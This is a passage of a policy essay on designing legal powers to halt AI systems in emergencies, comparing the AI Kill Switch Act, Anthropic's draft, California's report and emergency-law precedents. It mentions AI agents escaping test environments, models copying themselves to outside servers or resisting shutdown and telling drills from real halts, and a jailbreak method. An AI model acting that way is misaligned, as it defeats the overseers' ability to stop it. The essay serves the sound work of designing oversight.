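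One team's finding should be enough to start a short halt that a company can reverse the next day, because missing a real emergency is probably worse than halting a system needlessly. The second team can do its work while the system is off. Officials should have both findings before they do anything harder to undo.

### Who declares the emergency and who gives the order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security decides whether an incident has occurred, chooses the order, hears the company's request to reconsider it and sets the fine for disobeying. He must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither can stop him. If he does not answer the request within five days, it is denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the court no deadline, and the order stays in force while the judges consider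 the case.

In earlier emergencies, separating the person who declared the emergency from the person who gained the power seemed to help mainly against false alarms. An AI trigger is likely to produce many false alarms, so the separation is worth having here. For example, a technical body could certify that the trigger has been met, and the secretary could then decide how to respond. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could certify incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. But because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, it would be a poor check on that department's own orders, like the one in June.

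Anthropic's draft separates the roles more strongly by giving the decision to a judge. This can still be quick, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Officials spent most of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and could have seen a judge in that time. They would have had to show the judge evidence, and a demonstration that other models could do the same things might then have come out in days instead of weeks.

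But the draft has no fallback for an incident that moves faster than a court. The Clean Air Act provides one for pollution by letting the EPA issue sixty-day orders. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance, but requires an application to a court within seven days. Either approach would suit an AI halt, since the official could act at once but would soon need someone else's agreement to continue.

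Anthropic would benefit from a law that makes its models hard to stop. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's test is the risk of such harm, so an incident that did little damage could still qualify. Still, officials on that Friday in June would have struggled to show that a simple jailbreak could lead to losses on this scale.

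According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report gives the developer the first responsibility to contain a dangerous system, and the state steps in only if the developer can't or won't. The other proposals lack this condition. It keeps the repair with the people who know the system, but it leaves unclear when the state may step in if a company says it is still working on the problem. In June the government gave Anthropic a deadline of 90 minutes. A law should set such a deadline in advance, and make it shorter for a system that is already attacking someone than for a flaw that nobody has exploited.

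The size of the penalty also affects who really decides. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day leaves it no choice but to comply. One that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost of staying open. The bill partly deals with this by letting the attorney general ask a court for other relief. The European fine grows with the company but has a ceiling. If $50 billion were the larger company's whole turnover, that ceiling would be about $1.5 billion, which the American fine would reach after 75 days.

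### What an order may contain

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary order "action", which "may include" stopping a system from answering requests, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. These examples are all constraints, but "may include" does not limit the secretary to them. A secretary could claim that retraining a model, or lending it to a government laboratory, was also a proportionate action. A court might read the phrase narrowly because of the examples that follow it, but the company would have to obey in the meantime.

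Changing "may include" to "is limited to" would make the list exhaustive. The bill already mentions enough milder measures to complete it, including slowing a system, reducing its computing power, switching off one capability and returning to an earlier version. These measures now appear only among the things the secretary must consider when writing rules for companies.

A closed list should leave out retraining a model or redirecting it to new tasks, because whoever controls either one chooses how the model will behave afterwards. It should also keep the government from taking possession of the weights, which investigators can usually examine on the company's premises. The bill sensibly requires a company to preserve its weights and records as evidence, but it also lets the secretary subpoena documents and does not say whether weights count as documents.

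An order to switch off one capability is harder to classify. Anthropic's filter against the "fix this code" method changed what Fable would do, and disabling a capability might sometimes require retraining. The order can still be a constraint if it specifies the result, such as no longer producing working exploits for a given class of flaw, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it.

The bill gives the secretary too much power over users. He could have a company suspend any account he identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's own terms of service. Once an incident had occurred, he could use this power against a newspaper or a political campaign whose account had nothing to do with it. Limiting suspensions to accounts involved in the incident would remove most of the danger. The power to choose who may keep using a halted model is even more valuable, and the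 government came close to using it in June when it approved a list of partners for Mythos 5. An agency that halts a model because it is too dangerous for the public should have to stop using the model too, unless a judge agrees that the agency needs it to contain the incident.

The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, which is a weaker limit than California's duty to use the least restrictive measure that will work. Suppose a criminal uses one stolen account to make an AI system do $150 million in damage. Shutting down the whole system might be proportionate, but suspending the account would stop the harm without affecting anyone else. Nobody can be sure in the first hour which measure is the mildest that will work, so courts applying California's rule should judge officials on what they knew when they acted.

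The European power has the widest wording, since requiring a company to "implement mitigation measures" could mean almost anything, including retraining. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with the company beforehand and make any commitments the company offers binding. A company facing withdrawal from the European market has good reason to offer more than a court would order, as Boeing would have had while the 737 MAX was grounded. But the power concerns only models on the European market, so withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a system running inside a laboratory in California.

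California's report also recommends authority to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. A cap is a constraint, but the danger it addresses could last for years, so the cap belongs in ordinary law. There, companies can argue about the level before it takes effect, and officials don't have to claim an emergency to keep it.

### Older powers would still be available

Careful limits on a new power constrain officials only if they cannot use another power instead. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the export-control rules unchanged, so a government that could not meet the new trigger could still send another letter like the one of 12 June. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by barring every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. That rule is sound in principle but risky when combined with such a high threshold, because an agency that saw a smaller danger could not suspend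 the model.

State emergency laws raise the same problem. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people or property in extreme peril, and it lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. During the emergency, the governor may commandeer private property and personnel he considers necessary, if the state pays a reasonable price. He may therefore already be able to commandeer an AI company's data centre. It is uncertain how far this power extends, particularly to computers in other states and activities governed by federal law. But if an AI system were causing damage, a governor would have a reason to try using it, because state law gives him no narrower power, such as one to order that a model be stopped.

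If California adopts a shutdown power, it could amend the older act at the same time. The amendment could name loss of control over an AI system as a ground for an emergency, so that the state's response agencies could coordinate. It could also forbid the governor from commandeering models or the staff who run them. Other states could do the same more easily than they could set up a new AI regulator.

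### Preparing a halt before anyone needs it

The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down but does not require anyone to test that ability. California's report proposes that independent experts test it periodically, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The report also proposes that companies agree on containment plans with their cloud providers. These plans would cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as public access, which matters because OpenAI's agents were not a public product.

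A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown procedure is reliable. If a company shuts a system down once a month for a year without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the procedure fails less than about 22% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, it would need 299 successes in a row. Companies can run that many tests on single machines, where they cost little, and reserve full drills for checking whether staff know whom to call. Even a long run of successes is weaker evidence if the system can distinguish a drill from a real shutdown.

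Stopping a system may also cause harm, as it did at Lac-Mégantic after firefighters left a train's engine off. By 2026 some hospitals, banks and utilities may depend on a model that an order would switch off. The bill requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when he writes his rules, but not specifically when he issues an order. If each company had to write a fallback plan in advance, such as returning to an earlier model, the order could put that plan into effect, and officials would not have to choose a replacement during an emergency.

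All of this is more likely to work if companies report incidents quickly. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, but the attack on Hugging Face ended within three days. California's deadline of 48 hours, or 24 when a catastrophe is imminent, would be more useful, although OpenAI could not have reported its role until it had worked out that its own agents were responsible. A very short deadline also leads to more false alarms, which is another reason for officials to have the evidence reviewed a second time.

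The conditions for return need the same preparation because they give a regulator leverage. The bill sets none. California's report says that officials should withdraw an order once the imminent danger has passed, but not how they would know. Officials could include a test in the order when they issue it. If agents broke out of a test environment, for example, the company could restart them once an independent team had tried to break out by the same route and failed. Researchers might not understand the fault well enough to write such a test on the first day, but they could add it within a few days. A condition unrelated to the incident, such as free computing power for the government, would then be easy to recognise and refuse. The test would not settle how long an order should last if nobody meets it.

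### When a halt does not contain the system

A closed list is enough only if the developer can stop the system. The June order worked because Anthropic could cut off access to both models. If an AI system had copied itself to computers that its developer did not control, an order to the developer would not stop the copies, and the list would leave officials with no lawful next step. California's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. The AI Kill Switch Act would often not cover those servers, since a small hosting company with a stolen copy of a model would not have earned $500 million from it.

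The objection is correct, and it is the best argument for open wording like "may include". But open wording gives officials the wider power in every incident, even the many that a halt would end. A law could create a second, harder-to-obtain power to order the companies that own data centres, cloud services and networks to disconnect particular machines, accounts or connections and preserve what was on them. The owners would still run everything else. To use this power, officials would have to show that a halt had failed or could not reach the system, and both the secretary and a judge would have to agree. Such approvals can be quick, as those for protecting Silicon Valley Bank's depositors took only a weekend.

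The earlier inequality shows why a second approval should be required here but not for an ordinary halt. Suppose a second approver takes six hours and cuts the chance of a wrong order from 30% to 10%. If a mistaken halt does 10 units of harm, the second approval prevents 2 units on average, so waiting is worthwhile only if harm is accumulating more slowly than about 0.33 units an hour. If a mistaken network shutdown does 5,000 units of harm, the second approval prevents 1,000 units on average, and the threshold rises to about 167 units an hour.

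The delay could still be disastrous in the case the authority exists for. If harm doubles every 12 hours, it will be accumulating about 41% faster after six hours, and four times as fast if finding a judge takes a day. Duty judges and regular drills would shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Officials might also order a careless first halt just so they could say it had failed, so the judge would need to ask what they had tried.

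Preparing for the second authority would also create a lasting risk. Cloud companies would have to be able to find and disconnect one customer's machines within hours of a government request. That ability would exist even if there were never an AI emergency, and a government could use it against a dissident group or a rival's business. Requiring a judge's approval and making every disconnection public after the incident would give some protection. An American order has no force over a copy of the AI running on servers abroad, so the local government would have to decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

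## Expiry, renewal and review of emergency orders

If a company never passes the test for restarting its AI system, an emergency order could continue until somebody ended it. An end date is a weak safeguard against this if the official who holds the emergency power can also renew the order, as with the Campbell coal plant.

Much depends on whether an emergency continues or ends when the legislature does nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency with a signature, and it continues unless Congress acts to end it. A law could instead require the president to ask Congress for the votes to keep an emergency in force. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, designed such a scheme after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

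### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, defends a state of emergency that Congress could approve only after a major terrorist attack. The president could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if Congress was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for about two months. Each later extension would also last two months but would need a larger majority. In a chamber of 100 members, the votes would work like this:

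| Vote | Emergency has lasted about | Votes needed to extend it | Votes that block the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 week | 51 | 50 |
| Second | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Third | 4 months | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | 6 months | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 75 of the 100 members support the emergency every time. They could keep it going forever under a simple majority rule, but Ackerman's scheme would end it after about six months. The scheme also stops a president from letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day with 51 votes. The majority needed for a new declaration starts at the level the old one had reached and falls by one step every two months.

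The scheme also gives the opposition control of the committees that oversee the emergency. Opposition members would hold most of the seats and nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority party would choose one of them. The government would have to give the committees every document immediately, because a government that needed 80 votes would otherwise have a strong reason to hide its mistakes. The committees would decide what to make public. The members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department about the Anthropic order in June had no such right to documents, and much of what they asked for is still secret.

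Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that these emergencies would be short or rare. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time in a state of emergency. Politicians would also find it hard to tell grieving families that an attack on a shopping mall was too small to count as an emergency. After a few false alarms, the public might see declarations as political theatre.

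They also worry that repeated votes could make legislators more extreme, as deliberation tends to do in groups that mostly agree. Doubters may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. The majority in favour of an emergency might then grow as the required majority rises. Much useful security work, such as translating and comparing intelligence, is dull and never finishes. The government may need "narrow but constant power" for it, whereas Ackerman proposes broad power for a few months.

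Ackerman replies that the research on groups becoming more extreme studied juries, whose members are new to making decisions together, whereas politicians hear competing arguments all day. He adds that Congress already needs two-thirds majorities to override a veto, and nobody thinks this rule makes overrides more likely. His most convincing reply is that, under his scheme, the president would demand a vote every two months because the emergency power would otherwise expire. Congress ignored the reviews required by the National Emergencies Act because ignoring them had no consequences.

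Automatic expiry does not address the argument about narrow, constant power, which matters a great deal for AI. Companies have to report incidents and test their shutdown procedures even when there is no emergency, so those duties belong in ordinary law. Ackerman's rule would also be less secure in a statute than in a constitution, because a later Congress could repeal the 80% requirement with an ordinary law.

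### South Africa's strict law and the one it used

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version of rising majorities. Under section 37, as Acts Online reproduces it, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a majority of members, and every later one needs 60%.

When COVID-19 arrived, the government used a different law. On 15 March 2020 a minister declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. The rules that followed closed schools, confined people to their homes and, for a time, banned the sale of hot cooked food. Under the Act, as quoted in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), a state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister may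 extend it by a month at a time, any number of times, by publishing a notice. One such notice, the South African government's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), moved the end date from 15 March to 15 April 2022.

The president lifted the state of disaster after 750 days (Mntambo, *National state of disaster lifted after 750 days*). Counting monthly from June 2020 to April 2022 gives 22 extensions, none of which needed a vote. Under section 37, the same 750 days would have required one majority vote and seven votes of 60%. The governing party, the African National Congress, held 230 of the 400 seats, so it would have needed at least ten votes from other parties for each of the seven. In 1999 it had won 266 seats, enough to reach 60% alone, so the threshold protects the opposition only while no party holds that share of seats.

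The Democratic Alliance, then the official opposition, argued that the Disaster Management Act let the government create a state of emergency without the safeguards of section 37. The North Gauteng High Court had already rejected a similar argument from another party in 2020. On 27 February 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected the Democratic Alliance's argument by six votes to three. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) explains that the majority saw a fundamental difference between a state of disaster and a state of emergency. In a state of disaster, the Bill of Rights stays in force, and the government must justify each restriction in the ordinary way. In a state of emergency, the government may restrict some rights further if the emergency strictly requires it. The constitution allowed Parliament to give itself a veto over disaster rules but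 did not require it to.

The three dissenting judges thought disaster rules could restrict rights about as severely as emergency rules. Members of Parliament had held committee meetings and asked ministers questions, but disagreeing with the answers had no consequence. Courts could strike down an unlawful rule, but only slowly, and they had no power over a rule that was lawful but unwise.

The government may have had little choice about which law to use. Section 37 applies only if a declaration is necessary to restore peace and order, and a virus does not obviously disturb either. The looser law also left people with stronger rights in court, but it did not require the votes that make a section 37 emergency hard to prolong. So the problem of substitution, where officials replace a strict law with a looser one that has much the same effect, can arise even when they don't mean to evade anything.

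Officials are likely to use the looser law again once it has worked. The Conversation reports that the South African government declared a second state of disaster, over power cuts, less than three years after the first. The government withdrew it in April 2023, after about two months, while opponents were challenging it in court.

### Substitution in Britain, Michigan and Pennsylvania

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's strictest emergency law, lets ministers make regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers may then make new ones. No government made regulations under this power in the Act's first 20 years.

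In March 2020 ministers said they had known about COVID-19 early enough to pass a new law instead of using the Civil Contingencies Act, and Parliament passed one within a week. But the rules that kept people in England at home were made under an older law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. They took effect on 26 March, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, 39 days later. The seven-day limit in the Civil Contingencies Act may even have encouraged ministers to avoid using it.

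In Michigan, a 1976 law ended an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. The legislature refused to extend the COVID-19 emergency beyond 30 April 2020, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under a 1945 law that had no time limit. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law on 2 October. Three days later, the state health department reimposed many of the restrictions under a public health law.

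Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in May 2021 so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The governor had been renewing an emergency over opioid deaths every 90 days since January 2018. It ended in August 2021 because legislators declined to extend it. But that same month, the acting health secretary used older disease-control rules, rather than an emergency declaration, to order pupils to wear masks. The state's supreme court struck down that order in December.

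Courts stopped the substitution in Pennsylvania and one of the two in Michigan, but only after months in each case. A legislature could prevent more substitutions by setting a single time limit across all its emergency laws. For AI, every day that officials halt the same system because of the same incident would count toward the limit, whichever law they use. If a halt under a new kill-switch law had one day left, an export-control letter issued in its place would also last one day. Only evidence of a new danger would restart the count. The rule would not cover informal pressure, such as the request that delayed GPT-5.6, because such pressure involves no order.

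### Breaking the law openly

Statutes will not cover every danger, and officials may one day face a spreading AI system that they have no lawful way to stop. Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), argues that it is sometimes better for officials to break the law openly than to stretch its meaning. They would act, admit what they had done, and leave the public to approve or punish them afterwards. The public's approval could come as a pardon or a law protecting them from prosecution. Officials who might go to prison would probably act only if the danger was severe. Judges would not have to approve extreme measures in rulings that later governments could cite.

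David Dyzenhaus answers this argument in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He doubts that the illegal act would stay outside the law, since a statute excusing it afterwards makes it lawful. The public also can't count on officials to confess when they can claim that some existing law allowed what they did. He also warns of legal "grey holes", where people formally have legal protection but it does very little. He thinks these are worse than having no law at all, because they make the government's conduct look lawful. Dyzenhaus would rather have legislators and judges design procedures for hard cases. For example, a British tribunal for immigration cases involving national security lets a security-cleared lawyer challenge evidence that the person concerned may not see.

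Warrantless wiretapping in the United States supports Dyzenhaus's argument. From October 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The government kept this secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, then argued that the president had always had the authority. In 2008 Congress authorised much of this surveillance and shielded telephone companies from lawsuits. Congress gave this approval afterwards, but without the confession or personal risk on which Gross's safeguard depends.

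Gross's argument is stronger when an official has minutes to act and everyone will see the result, as when someone cuts the power to a data centre. The June order against Anthropic was closer to a grey hole, because officials cited a statute in a private letter and no court ruled on whether the statute applied.

### Courts, compensation and published findings

South Africa's Constitutional Court gave its judgment almost four years after the state of disaster ended, too late to help anyone who had lived under it.

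French administrative judges can move much faster. They have 48 hours to rule on an urgent claim that a public authority is violating a fundamental freedom in a serious and clearly unlawful way. On 18 May 2020, while the health emergency was still in force, France's highest administrative court used this procedure to stop the Paris police from using drones to check whether people were obeying pandemic rules. The judges only had to decide whether the police could lawfully use drones that could collect personal data, not how dangerous the virus was.

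The same procedure would suit many disputes over AI halts, because they depend on narrow questions that experts can test. In June, the court could have asked whether older models would produce the same exploit as Fable. But a claim that a system might have left hidden copies of itself would take much longer to check, and a judge with 48 hours might have to rely on whichever side had more experts.

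Compensation would encourage officials to check their evidence. Ackerman's scheme would pay innocent people for time spent in detention, and a similar rule could cover companies. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from a model, and the government must repay revenue lost from the fourth day of any halt later found to be a mistake. A mistaken 18-day halt would cost the government $150 million. Officials could still act at once, and the three days before compensation starts might be enough to check the report that prompted the halt.

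Taxpayers would bear this cost, so it might not worry the official who signed the order. Or it might worry the official so much that they release a dangerous system too early. The government should owe nothing if the company withheld evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Customers also lose money during a halt, but compensating all of them would be expensive, and many could switch to another model.

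Ackerman's scheme would end every emergency with an opposition-led inquiry that would publish a report within a year. AI systems change too quickly to wait that long. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, which would be a better deadline for AI. On the day it issued an order, the agency could publish its finding that the trigger existed, leaving out details that would help attackers, and it could publish the evidence within a month.

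### A timetable for AI orders

The table below combines these ideas for orders that halt one developer's system and orders that require other companies to disconnect machines the developer cannot reach. The periods are illustrative. Each row names who would have to approve the order at that point for it to continue.

| Time since the order | Halt of one developer's system | Disconnection of machines at other companies |
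|---|---|---|
| Start | The secretary of homeland security, after one technical team certifies the trigger | The secretary and a federal judge |
| 72 hours | A federal judge, with a finding from a second technical team | The judge, with a finding from a second technical team |
| 14 days | The judge, after hearing the developer and setting a test for restarting | A majority in both houses of Congress |
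| 44 days | The judge, if the agency has also begun an ordinary proceeding against the system | 60% of both houses |
| 104 days | A judge, after a full trial under ordinary law | 70% of both houses |
| 164 days, then every 60 days | No emergency extension | 80% of both houses |

The 14-day limit on disconnection matches the Cato Institute article's suggestion that a governor's AI emergency should lapse after about two weeks unless the legislature approves it.

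Congress has no role in halting a single system because the rising majorities Ackerman proposed for renewing emergency powers could protect a rich company. He wanted 21 members out of 100 to be able to free people whom the police had detained on suspicion. Under the same rule, 21 members could end an AI halt, and a rich company could afford to lobby every one of them. Halting one system is also the kind of dispute between an agency and a company that judges are used to deciding. Disconnecting machines across the economy would affect far more people, so legislators should have to take responsibility for it.

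Ackerman also wanted Congress to vote on all the emergency powers together, so that voters could see who was responsible. That might suit a general emergency, but in AI incidents a single vote on several orders would let an unnecessary halt continue alongside a necessary one. Each order should therefore have its own vote or hearing.

The June order reached Anthropic by letter late on Friday 12 June. Under this timetable, officials would have needed a judge's approval by late on Monday, and again by 26 June. If the judge had sided with the government both times, the halt could still have lasted 18 days, but officials would have had to defend it with evidence twice.

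A search for hidden copies of an AI system is a harder test. In the earlier example, searches had to find nothing for 13 months before the chance of a surviving copy fell below 1%. Keeping machines disconnected for that long would take seven votes in Congress, and the last four would each need an 80% majority. This is probably too strict if the danger is real. But most owners should get their machines back well before then, as soon as investigators have checked them, and the search could continue under ordinary warrants.

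Ending every disconnection on a fixed day would be simpler than requiring rising majorities, but a danger can outlast any limit. Poland's constitution limits states of emergency to 90 days plus a single extension of 60, and a government still facing a real danger on day 151 might feel that it had to break the law. Rising majorities would leave it a lawful way to continue, though one that becomes harder to use each time.

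### What an end date cannot undo

The end of an emergency order usually leaves in place what officials have already done under it. The British Act expressly provides for this, as did the clause that South Africa's opposition wanted to add to the Disaster Management Act. Some measures should last, because people would suffer if they ended. SAnews' *SA exits National State of Disaster* reports that the government kept its compensation scheme for vaccine injuries after lifting the state of disaster, which protected people with claims. But an agency that had halted an AI system could also retain copies of the model, access to the company's computers and commitments from its managers after its order ended.

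An agency that takes a copy of a model's weights should have to record every further copy and delete or return them all within a week of the order ending. An outside auditor should check that it has done so. Nobody can fully prove that a file no longer exists, and the more copies an agency makes, the more likely it is that one survives. If an agency made 20 copies and had a 98% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance that at least one survived would be about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰). With two copies, it would be about 4%.

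Singapore has tested a duty to delete emergency data. In 2020 it introduced TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system that recorded who had been near whom. Ministers said the data would be used only to trace infections, but in January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could obtain it under ordinary criminal law. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. In 2023 the government announced that it had deleted the data, apart from records connected with one murder case. The deletion seems to have worked, but it came nearly three years after the system began, and the police had already used some of the data. Ackerman calls a duty to delete surveillance data after an emergency "a partial solution at best", and the same is true of a duty to delete model weights, because an agency can learn a lot from a model before deleting it.

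Removing an official's access to a company's systems is easier than proving that a file has been deleted, because the company controls who can log in. Each password or digital key should stop working when the order ends, and an extension should require new ones. The company could then check its own logs to confirm that nobody had entered afterwards. This would fail if officials had installed their own software, so the order should forbid that or require an outside auditor to remove it.

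Promises a company makes during a halt should lapse with the order unless the company repeats them at least 60 days after its system returns. Conditions that fix the original fault should stay. Under this rule, Anthropic's filter against the "fix this code" method would have remained after June, but its offer of computing power for government tests would have lapsed unless Anthropic agreed to it again under less pressure.

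That agreement would still not be completely voluntary, because the government could issue another order. Suppose a halt costs the company $180 million, and the company believes that refusing would raise the chance of another halt by 10 percentage points. It would then agree to any terms that cost less than $18 million. During the first halt, it might have accepted terms costing ten times as much to avoid 18 more days offline. The waiting period therefore removes most of the pressure in this example. The remaining pressure depends on how hard it is for officials to issue a new order without new evidence.

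Officials who spend weeks inside an AI company learn how its models work, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. For the following year, the law could bar them from working for a rival developer or awarding contracts for which the company is competing. A wider ban would keep the government's few experts from working on the next incident.
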